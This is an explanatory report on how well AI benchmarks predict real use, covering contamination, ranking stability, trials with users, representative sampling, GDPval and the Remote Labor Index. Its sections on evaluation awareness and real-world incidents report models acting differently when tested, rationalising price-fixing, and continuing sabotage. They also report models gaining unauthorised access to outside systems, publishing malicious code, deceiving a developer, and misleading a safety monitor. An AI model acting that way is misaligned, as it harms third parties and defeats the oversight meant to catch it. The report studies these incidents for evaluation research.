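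New votes correct a version's score only for luck. If the versions really differ, the winner is the one Arena's users like best, and it will keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will tune models to the tastes of Arena's voters without making them better in general.

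In May 2025 LMArena (2025) published a policy under which, if more than 10 versions were in private testing at once, a rating stays "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in after release. The researchers' first recommendation was to require developers to publish the ratings of versions they withdraw, but developers still don't have to do this.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions secret makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its problems, tests and solutions. With a secret benchmark, users have to trust its makers to find such faults. Secrecy also diminishes with use, because a tester who sends questions through a developer's API reveals them to the developer.

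Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help, and models can saturate a secret test simply by improving. A compromise is to publish most of the questions and hold back the rest. Outsiders can then inspect the public part, and a model that does much better on it than on the hidden part is probably contaminated.

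Fresh questions let testers be more open, since they can publish each batch after using it. But scores are harder to compare over time, since July's questions may be easier than January's. Testers can re-test older models, as METR did when it expanded its tasks, but only while those models remain available. They can also repeat some questions in every batch to link the scores, as exam boards do, but those questions are the most likely to leak.

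*SSP-Bench* (2026) offers a way to interpret model rankings that change when fresh questions replace fixed ones. If the changes come from particular kinds of question, the benchmark is probably flawed. If they appear across all kinds, the models probably have weaknesses that the fixed questions didn't reveal.

The last remedy is to retire benchmarks. Developers have little reason to abandon a benchmark that makes their models look good, and changing it breaks continuity with their past claims. San Joaquin and colleagues want benchmark makers to plan for a benchmark's retirement from the start, number its versions and explain how to interpret old scores. If the makers don't act, a public body such as the European Union's AI Office could publish a list of retired benchmarks, with a right of appeal.

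Their grounds for retirement include saturation, contamination, frequent errors and tasks that no longer matter, but they set no numerical thresholds. A fixed expiry date would be simpler but hard to choose for a benchmark like SWE-bench Pro, where scores more than tripled in eight months. It would be better to retire a benchmark when the leading models' scores become statistically indistinguishable, as Akhtar and colleagues suggest. Either way, retirement interrupts the record of progress, and OpenAI's brief endorsement of SWE-bench Pro shows that a sound replacement may not be ready.

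### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

One defence of benchmarks is that the order of the models matters more than their scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites evidence from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, by contrast, don't carry over even between similar datasets.

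The evidence for language models is mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions on six benchmarks lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found that shuffling the answer choices changed the rank of 5 out of 11 models.

Differences in training may explain why image models ranked more consistently. Every model in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data, and some prepare their models more than others for a particular type of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that rankings on related benchmarks agreed much better after the researchers gave every model the same kind of practice at the task.

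Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much rankings depend on the choice of questions. On five benchmarks, they looked for questions that favoured some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal ability. They dropped the half of the questions that did this most strongly and ranked the models again. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order. But among pairs that had been within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the researchers dropped questions at random. On the fifth, about a third of these close pairs changed order either way.

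Safety tests show a similar pattern. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there across harm benchmarks and scoring methods, while a finance model in the middle moved across nine positions.

Benchmarks can therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly reliably, but they often can't rank close competitors, which are usually the models buyers are choosing between. A stable ranking may also measure the wrong quality, such as recall instead of reasoning. And rankings are little help in judging whether a model has reached a risk threshold in a developer's framework, because a model's rank doesn't show how much it can do.

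## How well do test results predict real use?

A benchmark can measure a skill accurately and still predict real use poorly. In a test, the model usually gets all the relevant information in one message, and the answer is scored by a program or against a rubric. Real users leave out information and misread replies, and the people who receive the finished work may expect more than the grader checks. The model may also behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested.

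### Chatbots and medical decisions

Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether they also help patients, by giving 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asking them to respond as if they were at home with the symptoms. One scenario described a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

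The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which would raise a success rate of 34%, for example, to about 48%.

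The transcripts help to explain the drop. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, down 26 percentage points from when they were given the full scenario. Participants often hadn't told them enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left important details out of their first message, and they added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

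The success rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance. The scoring may explain part of this second drop, since one relevant condition counted as success and a longer list is more likely to include one.

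The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

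The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants' rate. Their choices also varied much less than real participants' choices. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing the course of action and no higher at identifying the conditions.

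The trial ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far stronger. But the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested without users, so a lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. A newer model might help people more if it asked about missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation. Exam questions don't measure either skill. The researchers consider it unclear whether newer models' higher benchmark scores will mean better results for users. Their trial was also artificial, because the participants weren't ill and didn't feel a real patient's urgency.

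### Code that passes the tests

Programming agents often work alone for long periods, so much less depends on what the user tells them along the way. Whether anyone would accept their work matters more. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge that work, but in real open-source projects, maintainers also review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it.

In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

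Maintainers don't always agree, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points lower than their automated scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

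METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% rate. With 47 changes, that rate has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of fully acceptable changes barely rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems.

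The newest model in that study came out in September 2025. For later models, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers wrote the 150 tasks and specified which faults would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of those faults scores zero.

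In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the hardest 100, according to LLM Reference. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the later score comes from a revised version of the test that gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Newer models seem to write acceptable code more often, but the score depends so heavily on how hard the tasks are that nobody can use it to estimate how much ordinary AI-written code a maintainer would merge.

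### Do programmers finish sooner?

A company that buys a programming agent also wants to know whether its staff will get more done. METR tested this in early 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces METR's summary. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

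Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone relying on benchmark scores would probably have predicted that AI would make the tasks faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals ran from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown. METR also warned that the results were unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment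 harder.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of those five tasks out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year before.

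Estimates of the gains from 2026 models are larger but come from weaker methods. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how far such impressions had differed from measured results in the past.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which the maintainers' review gives reason to doubt. The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools, but nobody has yet measured the gain from them in a sound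 trial.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves much the same after release. Evaluation awareness threatens this consistency, because a model may behave more carefully when it detects signs of a test. The signs can be small, such as a message from a supposed colleague that reads as if another language model wrote it.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's reasoning traces and count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research did this in its tests of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic notes that models don't write down everything that affects their answers, citing tests in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the report published with the model). A count also can't show whether suspecting a test changed what the model did.

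Testers can restart a model from the middle of a recorded run, edit the evidence in front of it and see whether it acts differently. They can also ask the model what it thought, though the answers may depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic's researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead, but Anthropic describes its own evidence of this kind as weak.

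UK AISI says its sabotage tests are limited by evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In these tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem, but it may have recognised the test.

System cards have also described models that justify ignoring a rule. In one business exercise, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 still sometimes reason in this biased way, though less often than older models.

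### Models that took the real world for a test

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed cases of the opposite error. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

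Anthropic's incidents all began with capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that outside systems then installed.

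In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It revised that view in September after running experiments on the transcripts. When researchers edited the record to make the real internet easier to recognise, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the surrounding task were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

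The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

Training may have contributed to the error. Much of it takes place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may tend to assume it is in one. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was, because none combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution.

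UK AISI had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. It found 19 actions outside the permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to deceive an uninvolved developer into accepting harmful code. The developer's project never accepted it, and the institute found no real damage.

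Newer models do better in reconstructions of these events, but the reason is unclear. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training may explain the improvement. In October, UK AISI said it couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test, XenoSpectrum reports.

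The percentages are hard to apply to real use. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, and in these runs it was right. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

### Trials, usage records and monitoring

Testers can get closer to real use by running trials with people, building tests from records of past use, or monitoring the model after release.

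| Method | Cost | Speed | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with users | High, mostly for design, recruitment and expert scoring | Weeks to collect data, often months to publish | Participants can consent, and researchers can remove their names |
| Test built from usage records | High to prepare, low to repeat | Fast once the test exists | Private requests may reveal who made them |
| Monitoring after release | Continues for as long as people use the product | Fast, but only after users face the risk | Someone or something has to inspect users' activity |

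Paying participants can be a small part of the cost of a trial. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 each to 1,298 participants, or about £2,900 in all, but they also needed seven doctors, a testing platform and staff to analyse 2,400 conversations. Collecting the data took about eight weeks, but the results were not published in a journal until 2026, long after newer models had replaced those tested. A tester who kept the scenarios and scoring rules could repeat the trial on a new model much sooner. Expert work costs more, and FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in all.

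Usage records show what people ask AI models to do, and public records avoid most of the privacy problem. Epoch AI studied changes to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. By these estimates, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. However, these records have no control group, and merged changes leave out abandoned attempts.

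Recorded conversations are also hard to reuse with a new model, because a user's second message responds to the old model's first reply and may make no sense after the new model's. A tester can safely reuse the opening message, but testing with that alone leaves out the later exchanges in which many of the medical trial's participants went wrong.

Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, but monitors make mistakes too. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A different safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's.

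### When a cheap test is enough

An artificial test can be enough when it closely resembles the real task. A company that uses a model to sort invoices into fixed categories can test it on last year's invoices, because the result doesn't depend on a user describing a problem or interpreting advice. Artificial tests can also rule out unsuitable models. If a model fails basic medical questions, testers can reject it as a medical adviser without running a trial with 1,298 people. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the tester made a serious effort to get the model to show them.

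METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, as long as forecasters treat them as one piece of evidence among several. A developer can run a benchmark every day to check that an update hasn't damaged an existing skill, which would be impractical with a trial.

In tests of how a model tends to behave, a simple simulation is better for finding behaviour to investigate than for estimating how often that behaviour will occur in real use. The model may behave well because it detected the test, or badly because it correctly inferred that nothing was at stake.

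How much testing a product needs also depends on whether someone will catch its mistakes. If an engineer reviews every change that a programming agent makes, a company can reasonably start with benchmark results and monitor the agent in use. A medical chatbot's users usually can't tell when its advice is wrong, so its developer should run a trial with people before release.

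## What would a representative benchmark have to measure?

A pollster can estimate how millions of people will vote by asking about a thousand of them. The pollster defines a population, such as the registered voters of Ohio, gets a list of its members and picks people from it at random. Some groups reply more readily than others, so the pollster weights the answers. If people under 30 make up 20% of voters but only 10% of those who replied, each of their answers counts double.

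A representative benchmark would sample uses of AI the way a poll samples voters. Its makers would state which uses it covers, draw tasks, users and conditions from them, and weight the results so that the score is an estimate for all those uses. Only 7.0% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied entirely on random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and samples from each. A small set of tasks chosen in either way can be more valid than a large one, and it costs less to run.

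### Why there is no list to sample from

Nobody has a list of everything people do with AI. Each developer can see only the requests sent to its own products, and those records are private. It also isn't obvious what such a list should count. A tester could count messages, conversations, finished jobs or hours of work, and a week-long programming project would count as one finished job but thousands of messages.

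Last year's usage records are also a poor guide to what people will want from this year's model, because people stop asking for things that models do badly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calls usage patterns a lagging indicator of AI's effects, since a new technology can take decades to spread through an economy.

Occupational databases are the closest thing to a ready-made list of tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database. Government figures on employment and wages can supply the weights. But O\*NET describes what Americans do at work, so it leaves out homework, health worries and everything else people ask a chatbot in their own time.

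A model can't attempt a listed task such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" until someone adds files and instructions. Panels of experts can add these and judge whether the finished task is typical of their work. But experts may remember interesting cases better than dull ones, so testers should check the tasks against real records where they can.

### One model, three correct scores

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of writing tasks, 70% of coding tasks and 40% of health tasks. Its overall score is the average of these rates, weighted by each category's share of the benchmark. If the benchmark has 10% writing, 80% coding and 10% health tasks, the score is 0.1 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 + 0.1 × 40, or 69. Model B is weaker at writing (80%) and coding (60%) but better at health (70%).

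| Population | Weights (writing/coding/health) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 10/80/10 | 69 | 63 |
| Requests that users send | 50/30/20 | 74 | 72 |
| Requests, counted by how much a failure matters | 10/20/70 | 51 | 69 |

Model A's three scores are all correct, each for a different population. The choice of population also determines which model scores higher, since B is slightly behind A with usage weights but 18 points ahead with stakes weights.

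The stakes weights contain a value judgement. They multiply the usage weight for writing by 0.2 and the usage weight for health by 3.5, which treats a failed health answer as 17.5 times as serious as a failed piece of writing.

If a benchmark's makers publish a score for each category, anyone can apply new weights without running the test again. Reweighting can't make up for a category the benchmark leaves out, and the result may be imprecise. Suppose a benchmark has 50 writing, 400 coding and 50 health tasks. With the benchmark's own weights, model A's score has a margin of error of about 3.9 points. With the stakes weights, the margin grows to 9.6 points, because the 50 health tasks now determine 70% of the score. A benchmark with 50 writing, 100 coding and 350 health tasks would reduce the margin to 4.1 points with the same stakes weights.

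### What the sample has to cover

Real uses differ by user as well as by subject. An expert and a beginner may need the same answer but ask for it very differently. Patwardhan and colleagues report that models did worse on their tasks when the request came with less context.

A representative benchmark would also have to measure how well models work in different languages. The firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which many people use to compare models. The index consists mainly of English text, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm reports results for other languages separately, using a multiple-choice exam with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages. A good exam score in Yoruba is only weak evidence that a model can do a long office project in Yoruba.

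The sample also needs the right mix of short and long tasks, and of easy and hard ones. Benchmark makers tend to remove easy tasks, because tasks that every model passes don't help to rank the models. When Artificial Analysis dropped such questions from its factual test, AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Removing easy tasks is sensible for a ranking, but the score no longer estimates how often a model succeeds on ordinary questions.

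A representative benchmark would also have to account for tools and cost. A designer who works in Photoshop learns little from a test in which the model had to use a free substitute. Models with the same score can differ widely in cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on its index, but Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

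Testers also need to run each task several times to see whether a model is consistent. On one of its data-analysis tests, Artificial Analysis gives credit only when all five attempts are correct.

### Saying "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score, though it may do users considerable harm. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 questions, measures guessing separately. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

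The rates varied widely in fall 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. By early December, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67 and had the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Since it didn't get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate was around 57%. Its high accuracy put it first despite that rate. A model with a rate of 4% could match its net score with an accuracy of only 68%.

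In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, so a model gains by guessing whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. That may be fair for a pub quiz. But if a wrong answer about a drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore another weight that someone has to choose.

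### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI drew GDPval's tasks from occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that contribute most to total wages, as long as at least 60% of the occupation's O\*NET tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and classified them against the O\*NET list to make sure the tasks covered it broadly. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

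To grade the published tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work from a model and a professional, and picked the better one or called a tie. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours, because each task required nine comparisons of over an hour each. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute.

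Claude Opus 4.1, a competitor's model, did best in the 2025 paper, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which runs the 220 public tasks with AI judges. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. This version compares models only with each other, so it does not show how they now compare with professionals.

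GDPval samples work unusually carefully, but not at random. Experts devised the tasks, and each occupation has five, so a plain average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one. Five tasks are also far too few to judge a single occupation, because the standard error could be as high as 22 percentage points. The tasks exclude proprietary software, personal data and conversations with colleagues, which take up much of the working day for many people.

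### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started instead from the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, removed those they couldn't test fairly, such as local photography, which left 43. They then paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of past work, with the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After checking 550 projects from these freelancers and adding some from elsewhere, they kept 240, covering 23 categories.

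The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, which matches a random sample of Upwork jobs. The mix of work is less typical, with a lot of design, video and 3D projects, because freelancers chose which old projects to sell and evaluators had to be able to judge the results in a web browser. The index also excludes back-end programming, which models do comparatively well, so it may understate what they could do across Upwork as a whole. Leaving out projects that require dealing with people may have the opposite effect.

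Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but that is close to what chance would produce. When 97.5% of projects fail, two evaluators who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The automation rate counts a $200 project the same as a $10,000 one. Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", which weights each project by its price, so readers can use one set of results to study two populations.

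When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best automation rate was 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the updated results to July 2026 but gives the top score as 16.1%. With 240 projects, chance could explain the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but not Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current rate is probably higher.

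Some of the increase may come from better testing. Early models had one hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. The $150 limit is not far below the median price of the human work, which was $200.

The Center for AI Safety calibrated an AI judge on older models and tried to replace the human evaluators with it. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's architectural renders looked good because an image generator had made it, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

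Models' success rate didn't fall as projects got longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. METR's time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder, so it fits these projects badly. A test of remote work has to sample different kinds of work as well as different lengths.

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. On APEX-Agents, a test based on the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, it was 30%. Grading rules and tools account for some of the difference. But Brand and Burnham also point out that each benchmark covers less of the economy than its name suggests. They expect that even if AI achieves very high scores, people will delegate and check more of their work, but AI won't replace whole jobs.

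### How existing benchmarks compare with real jobs

Most benchmarks for AI agents don't start from a population. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks in total, onto O\*NET's occupations and skills. GPT-5 did the matching, using a sample of tasks from the larger benchmarks. When two people checked 90 examples, agreement was about 90%.

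The benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management work is 88% digital but makes up 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. The researchers attribute this to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to describe and a program can check the answers.

Whether a benchmark should match employment depends on its purpose. Programmers probably use AI agents far more than most workers do, so a benchmark of current use should contain much more than 7.6% programming. That benchmark would be a poor basis for forecasting AI's effect on the whole labour market.

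Coverage figures can also overstate how much work a benchmark tests. Together the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the work domains, and GDPval alone covers 47.8%. These percentages correspond to 13 and 11 of O\*NET's 23 job families, so a single matching task may be enough for a whole family to count as covered. A high score can reflect only a small part of a job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that leading models scored 0.88 for economists, on 114 items that covered only two of the ten relevant work activities.

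*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reduces the testing needed by sampling skills that many occupations share instead of testing each occupation. It starts from 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations that use computers. This approach works if skills transfer between jobs, so that a model that can analyse a shop's sales can also analyse a hospital's admissions. Testers would need to check that skills do transfer before relying on the results.

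### Average use and rare disasters

Even a perfect random sample of ordinary use is a poor way to find rare, dangerous failures. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The test therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but the model could still fail almost 1,000 times per million uses. Ruling out more than one failure per million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without a failure.

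The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so repeated tasks or evaluation awareness would weaken the result.

If testers know which kinds of conversation are risky, they can sample those much more heavily. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a possible overdose, and the model gives dangerous advice in 2% of those, or 20 times per million conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three possible overdoses and probably no dangerous advice. If testers used 3,000 overdose conversations instead, they would see about 60 failures and could estimate the rate as 2%, give or take half a point. Multiplying by 1/1,000 gives 20 per million, with a margin of error of about 5. They would still need usage records to learn that possible overdoses come up once in 1,000 conversations.

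Sampling ordinary usage doesn't work for attackers, who search for failures and then repeat them. A jailbreak that no ordinary user would type will almost never appear in a usage sample, but someone who knows it can use it every time. For misuse, testers need to use red teaming to find out how much skill, time and money it takes to make the safeguards fail.

An average can also hide a catastrophic failure that the test found. One such failure in 1,000 tasks lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, so testers should report these failures separately.

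### Who should choose the weights?

At present, whoever builds a benchmark usually chooses what it measures. OpenAI based GDPval on wages and GDP. *JobBench* (2026) objects that economic value favours tasks in which AI replaces people, and instead uses work that experts said they most wanted to delegate. Artificial Analysis divides its index equally between knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Guessing, which falls under general ability, counts for 5% of the total.

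Changes to that index in September 2026 erased Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra within a week, with no new version of either model. On September 3, Astra scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable, according to the firm's figures, which Willison (2026) quotes. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, added two tests of professional work and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. Astra was then four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and second to Fable. After another revision, Astra and Fable were level at 53, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.

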